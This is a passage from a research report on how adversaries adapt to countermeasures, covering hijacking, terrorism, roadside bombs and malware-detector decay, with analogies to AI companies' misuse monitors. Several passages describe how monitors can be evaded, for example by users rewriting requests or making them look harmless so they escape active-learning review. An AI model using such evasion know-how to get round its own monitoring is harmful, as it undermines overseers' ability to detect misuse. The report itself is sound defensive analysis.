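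The estimates cannot isolate the effect of metal detectors either. US airports installed them on 5 January 1973. On 3 February the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial, and two days later the US aviation regulator required a police officer at every passenger checkpoint, so Dugan and colleagues had to treat all three measures as one policy.

The researchers found that an earlier order for tighter screening, issued in January 1972, produced no drop in hijackings from US airports. Airlines could choose among several screening methods, some barely noticeable to passengers, and the researchers suggest that would-be hijackers were more likely to know about metal detectors. Attempts to reach Cuba became about a third less frequent after a Cuban law of October 1970 made hijacking a crime, and the researchers suggest that would-be hijackers knew about this law too.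 Both cases suggest that security measures work partly because people learn about them and stay away, an effect that a hidden measure cannot have.

### Whether the same people switched

The mixture of motives weakens the claim that hijackers turned to other attacks. An average of 16 hijackings per quarter implies about 320 between 1968 and 1972, but Dugan and colleagues classified only 123 as terrorist in the period up to 1985. Definitions of terrorism differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the people airport security stopped were not terrorists. Someone who hijacked a plane to get to Havana would be unlikely to turn to assassination. If so, much of the rise in kidnappings and assassinations must have come from other people, who may have had their own reasons.

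The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman made a related criticism in 2006, which they and their co-authors summarise in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016). They work on situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce crime by making specific offences harder, riskier or less rewarding. They argue that Enders and Sandler overlooked how much different kinds of attack vary in purpose and in the skills they require, so that a group capable of one kind may be incapable of another. They also object to treating terrorist organisations around the world as if they were closely connected.

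Enders and Sandler have reasons for treating them that way. Left-wing and Palestinian groups sometimes trained together, many groups shared enemies, and they copied one another's tactics. These links make it plausible that events in one region affected attacks in another, but they do not show that a group blocked from hijacking carried out the extra kidnappings.

A better test would follow particular groups. Among groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced, records in the Global Terrorism Database show both displacement and diffusion of benefits, depending on the type of attack, target and weapon. Clarke and Newman were right that displacement is not automatic, but it is a real effect in some cases.

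The criminologists also note that crime prevention measures in general often don't displace crime. In a 2009 review that Perry and colleagues cite, 68 of 102 studies showed no evidence of displacement, and 39 showed diffusion of benefits. The favoured explanation is that offenders learn to exploit opportunities in particular places and find it hard to start again elsewhere.

Terrorists may care more about their goals than burglars do, but Perry and colleagues argue that strong motives do not guarantee substitution. They give the example of suicide in England and Wales, where the total number of suicides fell substantially when household gas became less toxic. This is good evidence that determined people do not always find another way. But a suicidal crisis can pass, while an armed organisation can look for alternatives for years and replace members who lose motivation.

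### The West Bank barrier

Perry and colleagues tested their view on the barrier that Israel began building in mid-2002, during the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. Israel's security agency recorded 5,180 attacks from the Palestinian territories in 2001 and 2002, with 603 deaths. Nearly 500 km of a planned 560 km of barrier was in operation by the end of 2009. Most of it is a fence with sensors, and about 40 km is concrete wall. Part of the barrier runs through occupied territory, and it remains politically contested.

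The researchers compared attacks and deaths from 1999 to 2011 across six segments of the barrier, which Israel completed at different times. The different completion dates helped them distinguish the effect of the barrier from that of a waning uprising, which should have reduced attacks everywhere at once rather than segment by segment. They could also check whether attackers moved to unfinished segments. As a second test of displacement, they looked for a rise in attacks on Israeli settlements in the Palestinian territories, which attackers could reach without crossing into Israel.

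Research on Israel's West Bank barrier found that suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths all fell, with little if any displacement. Attacks and deaths also fell on the Palestinian side, by considerably more than earlier crime-prevention studies would suggest. In some locations, attackers switched to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

It is unclear how much of this decline the barrier itself caused. Israel combined it with patrols, checkpoints and military activity on both sides, and Perry and colleagues use "Barrier" for the whole package. They give the offensive operations that the Barrier made possible as one possible explanation for the fall in attacks on the Palestinian side. If so, the fall was a direct effect of military action, unlike the drop in vandalism across the English bus fleet.

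Israel built the most vulnerable segment of the barrier first, at the height of the violence, so attacks there had the most room to fall even without the barrier. Some of the decline may also have come early. Perry and colleagues cite a review in which 22 of 52 crime-prevention measures seemed to work before they began, apparently because of publicity and visible preparations. An analysis that treats the barrier's completion as the start of the policy would miss such an effect or attribute it to something else.

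The barrier is still the strongest evidence here that a measure can hinder a determined adversary without simply moving the violence elsewhere. It covered a whole route into Israel, whereas metal detectors protected one kind of target. An AI company that launches a new monitor in the same month as mass account bans and lawsuits would also struggle to tell what had reduced misuse.

### Moving to other countries and softer targets

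After September 11, 2001, rich countries spent heavily on security, and many analysts expected terrorists to move to poorer ones. *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography* (Enders and Sandler, 2005) tested this with data from 1968 to 2003. It found no general shift to poor countries, partly because they already suffered most of the attacks, but attacks that killed or injured Americans did shift to them. Attacks also shifted from Europe and Africa to the Middle East and Asia, particularly when the targets were American.

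The earlier study had only nine full quarters of data after the attacks. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used a vector autoregression on data from 1994 to 2013 and found that attacks on US targets fell significantly both inside the country and abroad. They argue that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are absorbed in local conflicts and only a handful have ever managed to operate in other countries, so most of these groups were not going to attempt the attacks that stronger US borders blocked.

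The longer study is the better guide to lasting effects, but the two studies' findings are partly compatible, since attacks can move between regions while their total falls. Neither study shows that security alone caused the changes, because the war in Afghanistan and a worldwide campaign against al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, began at the same time.

Armed groups in civil conflicts appear to switch targets more readily. Onder (2024), in *Target Hardening and Non-State Armed Groups' Target Selection*, studied pairs of governments and armed groups in India between 2004 and 2016. When the government hardened some targets, groups turned to soft ones, which include civilians. They attacked soft targets less often when more of their attacks on hard targets had succeeded. Clarke and Newman's objection about unconnected organisations largely doesn't apply here, because the data link attacks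 to particular groups.

### When attackers switch, and what the counts leave out

Differences in the alternatives each adversary had explain some of the conflict between these findings. Substitution looks strong when another target within reach serves the same purpose, as it did for the armed groups in India. It looks partial for terrorist hijackers, who could take hostages elsewhere but needed different skills and preparations to do it. It is nearly absent when people want the blocked thing itself, such as passage to Cuba, or when the alternative is beyond their abilities, such as an attack on another continent.

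By this reasoning, AI companies should expect misusers to switch providers more often than they switch kinds of misuse. A fraudster whose requests are blocked can open an account with a competitor in minutes, without learning a new skill, and so has little reason to take up hacking instead.

Attack counts also do not show a security measure's true-positive rate. The aviation data that Dugan and colleagues used include only hijackers who had passed the airline's security gate, so they omit anyone arrested at the ticket counter. A fall in recorded attempts therefore reflects both people whom airport security caught and people who stayed at home. An AI company would want to know the proportions, because a monitor that deters many users but catches few would do badly against anyone willing to take the risk.

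The counts also leave out attacks that a group considered and dropped. Dugan and colleagues had no data on what hijackers believed about the security measures, so they had to infer those beliefs from behaviour. These studies therefore record how a reflexive adversary responds without recording the beliefs behind the response.

### How long attackers take to learn

Attackers can copy a successful method within weeks. Dugan and colleagues describe Holden's 1986 study of US hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Each successful hijacking for ransom or similar demands led to an average of two further attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75, with a median delay of 60 days. Failed attempts had no such effect. On these averages, a wave of ransom hijackings sustains itself only if at least half of the attempts succeed, so a defence can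 end the wave without stopping every attacker.

Dugan and colleagues found that new hijacking attempts came sooner after a series of successful hijackings close together, but not after a similar series of attempts when successes and failures were counted alike. They also estimated that a typical hijacking from a US airport had a 30% chance of success before the security measures of early 1973 and a 5% chance afterward.

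Terrorism also rises and falls in longer cycles. *A time‐series analysis of transnational terrorism* (Enders, Parise and Sandler, 1992) looked for regular cycles in attacks from 1970 to 1989. The cycles lasted about 11 months (3.6 quarters) for threats and hoaxes, nearly two years (7.2 quarters) for bombings, and four and a half years (18 quarters) for hostage-taking and assassinations. Attacks with more complex logistics had longer cycles.

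Enders and Sandler think the number of attacks rises and falls in cycles because terrorists and the authorities respond to each other, which takes longer when operations are complicated. If the same holds for AI misuse, a monitor for crude spam would need replacing sooner than one for elaborate intrusions. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is limited because twenty years of data contain only about four cycles of 18 quarters, and a cycle in the number of attacks doesn't measure how long any particular defence lasted.

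Airport screening lasted longer than any of these cycles, though its record was uneven. Perry and colleagues write that hijackings stayed low until 2001, especially given the growth in air travel. Dugan and colleagues' annual counts for flights from US airports vary more: 39 in 1969, 2 in 1973, 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. They record none from 1992 to 1999 and one failed attempt in 2000.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 came more than 28 years after metal detectors were introduced. Perry and colleagues call the attacks the classic example of adaptation in terrorism. The hijackers exploited weaknesses in passenger screening, and their aim differed from that of the people screening had originally stopped. Most earlier hijackers wanted to travel or bargain, and needed to survive. Eight years without a hijacking were good evidence only that screening deterred people like them.

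The interval is weak evidence of how fast screening decayed, because the weaknesses may have existed for decades before anyone had both the wish and the means to exploit them. During that time, the record would have looked the same if there had been no weaknesses. Even the official measure of success was suited to the earlier kind of hijacker. The US aviation regulator counted a hijacking as successful only if the hijackers reached their destination and avoided immediate death or arrest. Dugan and colleagues note that the September 11 hijackings would count as failures under this definition.

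## Case histories and timing data on how armed groups got around countermeasures

Attack counts can show that a group changed its behaviour after a new security measure, but they rarely show who noticed the measure, how the group learned what the measure did, or how long the group took to respond. Case histories sometimes include these details because they follow one group through several rounds of measure and response. However, they are a biased sample, because people tend to write histories of groups that adapted.

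### Four groups that survived

RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, compares the Provisional IRA in the United Kingdom, Palestinian groups including Hamas, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and Jemaah Islamiyah and its affiliates in Southeast Asia. The researchers read published accounts and interviewed police, intelligence and academic experts. They listed the defences each group faced, including surveillance, barriers and forensic science, and sorted the groups' responses into four strategies.

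| Strategy | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Change practices | Palestinian groups varied who carried out attacks | Most Israeli authorities decided that profiles of suicide bombers were not useful |
| Change technology | Palestinian groups in Gaza turned to rockets | Rocket attacks rose from 94 in 2003 to 308 in 2004 |
| Avoid the defence | The Provisional IRA moved its London attacks | Later attacks took place outside the heavily watched financial district |
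| Attack the defence | The Provisional IRA made false reports to a police tip line | A former leader wrote that many soldiers came to distrust the line |

The strategies overlap. Rockets, for example, were both a new technology and a way to avoid the fence around Gaza. They also complicate the encouraging results from the West Bank barrier, because a comparison of segments of that barrier would not count rockets fired from Gaza. However, the rockets were an inferior substitute because they were very inaccurate and worked only in Gaza. Five attempts to produce them on a large scale in the West Bank failed.

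RAND chose conflicts in which the government had tried many defences and the group had kept operating. The researchers acknowledge that this favours sophisticated groups, but argue that the bias matters little because al-Qaeda is sophisticated too. The bias matters more for AI companies, because many of the people who misuse their models probably have little skill or persistence. The cases also cannot be used to estimate how often countermeasures fail, because the selection excluded any group that a countermeasure had destroyed.

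### How the groups learned what had changed

The Provisional IRA sometimes provoked the security forces and watched how they reacted. It also learned about police techniques from captured members and their trials. An AI company may similarly reveal how it detects misuse when it bans an account or takes a user to court.

During one period the group's bombs stopped working as planned, and it had no practical way to find out why. It resorted to trial and error, which took a lot of time and effort but eventually succeeded. Hiding the cause seems to have delayed the group's response without preventing it. The group also found ways around the security forces' vehicle-tracking and computer systems without learning how they worked internally.

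The speed of feedback probably explains much of the difference in response times. A bomber soon knows whether a bomb has worked, but someone under surveillance may notice nothing until an arrest months later. Similarly, a monitor that blocks a request gives the user immediate feedback, while one that quietly passes an account to investigators delays it.

RAND calls the period before a group finds a response the "window of effectiveness". Its length depends on what the group must learn to get around the defence and how quickly it learns. The window can close almost at once if another group already knows how. All four groups avoided communications they believed the authorities could monitor, a precaution that is easy to write down and share. Skills that need equipment and practice spread less easily. Police experts told RAND that some republican groups that drew members from the Provisional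 IRA had gone back to simpler methods because they could not make the more advanced ones work.

The RAND study does not systematically measure how long countermeasures worked before armed groups got around them, and some still worked when it was published. For example, Palestinian groups had no known response to one Israeli measure that protected emergency crews.

### Defences that remain useful after a group has found a response

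The Provisional IRA found a way to defeat the security forces' vehicle checks, but it took so much preparation that members could not always do it. The checks could still catch anyone who skipped the preparation. RAND calls the continuing burden of such preparation a "drag" on the group. Interviewees thought it mattered more in England, where the group relied on small, isolated cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had more people and support. A misuse monitor could similarly keep catching careless or hurried users long after skilled ones had learned to avoid it.

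RAND's design advice follows from the expectation that most defences will eventually meet a response:

- Test a defence against all four strategies before deploying it, even if adversaries will never see it directly, as with a database.
- Work out what an adversary would need to know to defeat it, and whether the adversary could learn this by probing.
- Build defences whose settings or procedures can change, because a fixed system gives adversaries a stationary target.
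- Keep alternatives partly developed, and count the cost of doing so.
- Compare the price of the defence with the price of defeating it.
- Consider what the adversary will become by adapting. Israeli measures gave Palestinian groups a reason to seek help from Hizballah, the Lebanese armed group, and those ties could outlast the original problem.

The advice is sensible, but RAND did not compare flexible defences with fixed ones, so the cases cannot show how much extra time flexibility gives defenders.

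### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

The contest over homemade roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan left a better record of dates and costs. In 2003 the US Army set up a small task force to counter the bombs. Atkinson (2007), in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, reports that officers were already discussing how to disrupt the groups before they built and placed the bombs. But much of the money went into protecting troops from bombs already in place.

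Roadside bombs remained a threat to US troops in Iraq after their protection improved. On 3 August 2005, the deadliest roadside bomb they had yet encountered exploded beneath a 26-ton armoured carrier (Atkinson, 2007, *You can't armor your way out of this problem*). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, roadside bombs had caused more than 7,700 American casualties by May 2005 and roughly twice that number by the end of 2006. ABC News' *The Danger of Roadside Bombs* reported that Iraqi forces, who had less training and weaker vehicles, became more tempting targets as US forces became harder to hit.

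Individual bombs meanwhile became much less effective against US troops. War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* reports that the number of attacks needed to cause one casualty in Iraq rose from five to 20, partly because of armour and other protective equipment. In the U.S. Army's *Organization Makes Progress Defeating IEDs*, the head of the US counter-bomb organisation said that insurgents needed four to five times as many bombs per casualty as they had three and a half years earlier, but that the number of Americans killed and wounded had stayed about the same.

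These figures are consistent if insurgents were planting four to five times as many bombs. Suppose 500 bombs had once caused 100 casualties. At the later rate, 2,000 bombs would cause the same number, whereas at the original rate they would have caused 400. A commander would need to track both casualties and bombs per casualty, since looking only at the first would make the defences seem useless and looking only at the second would make the problem seem nearly solved.

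Roadside bombs were cheap, so insurgents made up for a lower success rate by planting more of them. The fraud gang in the earlier economic example instead made far fewer attempts when each one became four times as expensive. People who misuse AI may respond as the insurgents did when another attempt costs them almost nothing.

In Iraq, the number of attacks eventually fell too. War on the Rocks dates the sharp decline from June 2007, six months after a 15% increase in US troop numbers and as the "Awakening", in which Sunni groups turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, was beginning. The Wilson Quarterly says troops received more precise countermeasures before bombs became rare in much of the country that summer. Nobody can say with confidence how much each of these causes contributed. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) reports that in November 2008 a congressional subcommittee found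 it "impossible to demonstrate" which of the counter-bomb organisation's programmes worked. By then the organisation employed 3,000 people and spent more than $4 billion a year.

Later casualty figures are even harder to interpret because fewer soldiers were exposed to bombs as US combat troops left Iraq. CSIS's *Afghan and Iraqi Metrics and the IED Threat* reports that bombs wounded about 336 US soldiers a month there from 2004 to 2008 and about 25 a month in 2010.

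The success in Iraq did not carry over to Afghanistan. In October 2009, GAO, the US government's audit agency, testified in *Warfighter Support* that bomb use was beginning to decline in Iraq but that incidents had risen significantly in Afghanistan.

### A stable success rate that hid both sides' improvements

The best data on Afghanistan come from *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018), which uses declassified military records of 94,679 bomb-related events between 2006 and 2014. About 39% were explosions. In the rest, troops found a bomb already in place or a store of bombs or materials.

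They found no meaningful improvement in nine years. In one of their models, the share of bombs that exploded rose slightly, from about 37% to 40%. The chance that an explosion would injure or kill members of the international coalition showed no clear change.

War on the Rocks gives a more favourable account, in which the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40% in the earliest months of both wars to 60% by the end of 2011. Different starting dates may explain some of this disagreement, because Trebbi and colleagues' data begin more than four years into the Afghan war. If most of the improvement came early, their data would not show it.

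Countermeasures could work for a time even though the overall trend was flat. Trebbi and colleagues describe one that reached Afghanistan and that insurgents effectively countered between 2006 and 2007. In another case, insurgents changed their bombs after troops received large numbers of a new detector, and the coalition deployed a different detector in 2010. Canadian troops had vehicles that withstood the bombs then in use until the Taliban noticed the failures and adapted. The US also spent $2.3 billion on a countermeasure, and insurgents responded by switching to an alternative that cost them about the same as before.

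The coalition's results don show how quickly each defence lost effectiveness, because the coalition kept changing its defences. A stable success rate could mean that each defence lasted for years, or that each failed within months and was replaced in time. A company that retrains its monitor every month could likewise see equally stable results whether each version would have stayed accurate for years or only for months.

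The Afghan police are a better comparison, because their equipment changed little. Their risk of casualties from an explosion rose during the war. Trebbi and colleagues assume that coalition troops would have suffered the same rise without new equipment, and estimate that the investment prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties. They put its cost at $80 billion or more, about $94 million for each such attack. The estimate is rough, because the police travelled in different vehicles and the mix of targets changed as foreign troops withdrew.

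The researchers also acknowledge that they infer insurgent learning instead of measuring it. They spent more than two years trying to get records of the countermeasures declassified, but the material was too sensitive. Without those records, they cannot rule out that some equipment was ineffective from the start.

By contrast, the success rate of Islamic State's bomb attacks in Iraq fell from 80% in 2014 to less than 50% in 2015, even as attacks increased, according to IHS, a commercial data provider. IHS partly credits the training of Iraqi forces. The fall shows that attackers do not always restore their success rate immediately, though one year is too short to show whether the improvement for defenders lasted.

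### Why recorded response times are too short

Histories of these wars make adaptation look faster and more reliable than it was. They tend to include clever responses because those make good stories, while a group that tries for a year and gives up may leave no record. Suppose a government introduces ten countermeasures. Adversaries defeat four of them, after 3, 6, 6 and 9 months, and the other six still work after five years. The average recorded response time is six months, but most of the countermeasures have lasted at least ten times as long.

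A sound estimate has to include the six surviving cases, which statisticians call "censored" because observation ended before the event occurred. Neither the RAND cases nor the roadside-bomb histories list every countermeasure with the dates it was introduced and failed, so we cannot estimate a typical half-life from them. They do show that a skilled group with quick feedback can respond within about a year.

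### The progress curve

Johnson and colleagues tried to measure the pace of an insurgency without identifying individual countermeasures. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, borrowed the progress curve, which industrial researchers use to describe how workers speed up with practice. They applied it to "fatal days", on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province of Afghanistan or Iraq:

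τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

τₙ is the nth interval between fatal days, τ₁ is the first interval, and b is the rate of escalation. Fatal days get closer together if b is positive, stay evenly spaced if b is zero, and get further apart if b is negative. The table shows the effect of b when the first interval is 100 days.

| b | 4th interval | 25th interval | 100th interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 200 days | 500 days | 1,000 days |
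| 0 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 0.5 | 50 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| 1 | 25 days | 4 days | 1 day |

The explanation takes its name from the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The insurgency is the Red Queen, and the stronger but slower military is the "Blue King". Johnson and colleagues assume the rate of fatal days is proportional to the Red Queen's lead. If the military matches every advance, the lead does not grow and b is about zero, which *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) describes as an even match. If the military never adapts, the lead grows by the same amount at each step and b is 1.

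Between these extremes, the researchers treat each change in the lead as a coin toss. After n tosses, the typical distance from the starting point is proportional to √n, so b is 0.5. The provinces' values of b varied widely around 0.5. The model also predicts that the military will be ahead in about half of provinces, which would explain why only about half had enough fatal days to analyse.

This explanation does not require the insurgents to learn anything. The researchers note that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents get ahead through clever tactics or luck. A value near 0.5 is therefore poor evidence of adaptation. More patrols could also produce more fatal days without any change in insurgent skill. Johnson and colleagues reply that the intervals between fatal days grew longer in Iraq after troop numbers rose, so more soldiers did not necessarily mean more deaths. That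 is a fair answer for Iraq but does not rule out the effect in individual Afghan provinces. The data also omit attacks that killed no soldiers, so they cannot show whether insurgents succeeded more often or just tried more often.

The researchers' most striking result was a close relationship between the first interval and the rate of escalation across Afghan provinces:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25

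A province with a first interval of 30 days would have a b of about 0.09, and one with a first interval of 300 days would have a b of about 1. By the 20th interval, fatal days would be 23 days apart in the first province and 15 days apart in the second.

Part of this relationship may be a statistical artefact. The formula implies that the curves for all provinces cross near the 13th interval, at about 24 days. That could happen by chance if provinces had similar typical intervals and differed mainly in their starting values, because a curve that starts too high must fall more steeply to fit the rest of the data.

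The formula made useful predictions. The researchers left out one province at a time, estimated the relationship from the others, and forecast the missing province's fatal days from its first interval alone. Even the worst forecast had the right order of magnitude. Later fatal days tended to arrive more slowly than predicted, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the military was improving. When a conflict changed course, they could restore accuracy by restarting the count, but allowing restarts makes the theory harder to refute.

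Johnson and colleagues doubted that publishing such a forecast would lead insurgents to invalidate it. They compared insurgents to commuters, who know when traffic jams will occur and still join them because work hours and a shortage of roads limit their choices. The supply of explosives and local support limits insurgents in a similar way. This argument is plausible for a forecast of how often a whole insurgency will attack, but it is less reassuring for a misuse monitor, which makes predictions about single requests that a user can rewrite in seconds.

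## Long-run measurements of malware, spam and fraud detectors

Researchers who study malware, which is software written to do harm, can measure how long a single defence lasts. Histories of wars and hijackings seldom show this, because governments kept changing their defences. Malware researchers train a detector on programs collected up to a certain date, then test it, without updating it, on programs from each later month or year. Any fall in its detection rate must therefore come from changes in the programs. Archives hold millions of dated programs, so one experiment can cover a decade.

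### Tests that respect the calendar

By 2018, published detectors of Android malware looked almost perfect, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged programs that really are malware, with recall R, another name for the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that faulty tests had inflated these scores. Researchers often split their programs at random into training and test sets. With programs from 2014 to 2016, they would train the detector on some malware from 2016 and test it on some from 2014. Malware also comes in families of close variants, and a random split puts members of nearly every family in the training set. In real use, a detector must classify malware from families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

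Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training program must be older than every test program.
- The harmless and malicious programs in each test period must come from the same dates. If all the malware is older, a detector can score well just by telling old programs from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

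The researchers applied the rules to two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016.

| Detector | F1, random split | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The share of malware mattered as much as the dates. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test apps, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on the same later period, but a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

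Tests of AI misuse monitors can have the same flaw. If researchers collect hundreds of similar prompts from one group of users and divide them between the training and test sets, the monitor only has to recognise prompts much like those it has already seen.

### Area under time

To compare frozen detectors, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1

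N is the number of test periods and f(k) is the detector's score in period k. The formula averages the scores, with half weight for the first and last periods, so a detector that stays perfect gets 1. The realistic scores in the table, 0.58 and 0.32, are AUT values over 24 months.

Because AUT is an average, it doesn't show when a detector's performance fell. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three successive periods has an AUT of 0.6, and so does one that scores 0.6 throughout. The timing matters to anyone deciding when to retrain. In the 2015–16 test, a third detector, based on deep learning, had the highest AUT, 0.64, but DREBIN did better for the first few months, so a company that retrained every quarter might reasonably have preferred DREBIN.

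### Decay over a decade

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled the longest record, just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and did not update them afterwards. The table gives the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and did best at the start.

| Test period | Middle of period, years after end of 2014 | Malware caught | Points lost | False-positive rate |
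|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–14 | 0 | 98.3% | 0 | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 2 | 49.5% | 48.8 | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | About 7 | 35.9% | 62.4 | 1.3% |

These figures give a rough half-life, the time a detector takes to lose half of the detection rate it will eventually lose. If LightGBM's detection rate settles at 35.9%, the total loss is 62.4 percentage points, and LightGBM still catches 67.1% of malware when half of that is gone. If the rate fell steadily from 98.3% to 49.5%, it reached 67.1% after about 15 months.

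The real decline was more abrupt. The standard deviation for 2016–17 is 31 points, which implies that LightGBM caught very roughly 70–80% of malware in 2016 and 20–30% in 2017. On those figures, the halfway point comes after about 20 months, and most of the loss happened in a single year. Extrapolating from the detector's 2016 results would have greatly overestimated how much malware it caught in 2017.

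The curve has other weaknesses. LightGBM's false-positive rate halved, whereas decay in the strict sense is measured at a constant false-positive rate. An operator could have caught some of the missed malware by lowering the threshold until false alarms returned to their old level. The final average is also unreliable because it weights each year equally, although Haque and colleagues had 46,355 malicious apps from 2020, 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025.

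Other datasets show slower or smaller losses. Haque and colleagues repeated the test on an older dataset, API Graph, with training data from 2012. Detection fell from about three-quarters of malware in 2013 to about half in 2014, then stayed slightly above half from 2015 to 2018. *Moirae* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% in 2017 to 62% in 2021.

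Detectors can lose little accuracy over a few weeks. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of more than three million files of several types, includes a detector that caught 94.5% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. The test files first appeared one to twelve weeks after the newest training file.

General-purpose AI models may age more slowly than specialised detectors. *Moirae* describes a system of AI agents that run an app and judge its behaviour, with no training on labelled malware. The system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, although it caught only about 77% of malware in the final year. The comparison may favour the agents too much, because if their underlying models learned from material written after 2021, they may have known about malware that appeared after the older detectors were trained. That would break the first of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules.

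### How much retraining recovers

Retraining helps a lot, but experts have to label the new examples. Pendlebury and colleagues measured this trade-off using active learning, in which experts label only the examples that the detector classifies with the least confidence. The table shows the AUT for F1 over the 24 test months, with monthly retraining.

| Apps labelled over 24 months | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
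|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

For both detectors, labelling a tenth of the apps gave more than 90% of the benefit of labelling them all. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day. At that rate, labelling a tenth of the apps (7,189) would take 90 days, and labelling them all would take 900, longer than the test itself.

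Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested malware detectors with and without retraining, holding the false-positive rate at 1%. On Windows files, a detector trained on one month of data and never updated caught an average of 56.6% of malware over the following months. Monthly retraining on fully labelled data raised this to 86.7%, and labelling only the most useful 10% of files raised it to 85.5%. On Android, retraining raised detection by less, from 72–75% to 82–83%.

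The Windows data combine two collections that were sampled differently, so part of the drop may come from the change in sampling. The dates that Minnei and colleagues give for their Android training and test data overlap, which could make the frozen detectors look better than they were.

Minnei and colleagues also tried retraining without experts, by having the detector label new files and then training it on its most confident labels. On Windows files, this lowered detection from 56.6% without retraining to between 47% and 52%, because training on wrong labels reinforced the detector's mistakes. An AI company that retrained a monitor only on the monitor's own verdicts would run the same risk. Self-labelling did help when experts had first labelled 1% or 2% of the new files.

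Keeping old examples in the training data also helps. Haque and colleagues updated one detector each year using only that year's apps, and another using all the apps collected so far. After the 2022 update, the first had an average F1 score of 76% across all the years in the dataset, and the second had 85%. This fits the earlier suggestion that keeping older spam in the training data might stop a spam filter from cycling between good and bad performance.

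The extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even after retraining. Active learning also has a weakness against deliberate evasion, because it sends experts the cases the classifier is unsure about. An adversary could therefore avoid expert review by making a request look clearly harmless.

### Ordinary drift or deliberate evasion

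The LightGBM detector in *LAMDA* got worse over time even though nobody was trying to beat it. Its developers built it years after most of the test apps appeared, so the people who wrote malware in 2017 could not have studied it. Its losses came from ordinary changes in software, new kinds of malware, and attempts to evade other detectors that happened to work against this one too. These curves therefore don't show how fast criminals learn to beat a detector, and a monitor that adversaries can probe every day might decay faster.

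The curves can also miss evasion that happens before a program's release. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often check early versions against public detection tools. Such evasion lowers the detection rate from the program's first day, so in a test that began that day, the detector would appear poor from the start rather than getting worse over time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that researchers generally don't know when a piece of malware was created. The date on file is often when a defender first saw it.

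Labeling errors can also distort these measurements. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and as harmless if none did. Malware that every product missed was therefore labeled harmless, and a detector that also missed it was scored as correct. The malware best at evading detection is the most likely to be left out of the count of misses.

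One way to look for evasion is to compare harmless and malicious programs over the same period. Ordinary changes, such as a new version of Android, should affect both, while evasion changes only the malicious ones. In *LAMDA*, the false-positive rate stayed low while the detection rate fell sharply, and Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behaved more consistently. That is plausible, but a detector that treats anything unfamiliar as harmless would produce the same pattern even if both groups had changed equally. It would be better to measure directly how much each group's features changed, without relying on the detector's classifications.

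The frozen detectors in *LAMDA* had higher F1 scores from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. Deliberate evasion should only make detection worse, as Sethi and Kantardzic argued, so the most likely explanation is that the mix of malware shifted back towards kinds the detectors could recognise. Haque and colleagues found only ten malware families that appeared in every year of the data up to 2024, and most of them kept fairly stable features. Much of the decay may therefore come from new families replacing old ones, although some developers presumably start new families because detectors have learned to recognise the old ones.

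*EMBER2024* comes closer to separating novelty from evasion. It tested one detector on two difficult groups of malware, each mixed with the same harmless files. It scored the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every malicious file ranks above every harmless one.

| Malware added to the harmless files | Score |
|---|---|
| Families absent from the training data | 0.90 |
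| Files that antivirus products initially failed to detect | 0.57 |

New malware families were a fairly minor problem for the detector, but files that had already evaded other products were a serious one. Those products did not include the detector itself, so a file that evades some detectors seems more likely to evade others. An AI company's new monitor may therefore be less accurate from the start if the company's users have already learned to evade a competitor's monitor. However, antivirus products also miss some files by chance, so not every file in the second group was designed to evade detection.

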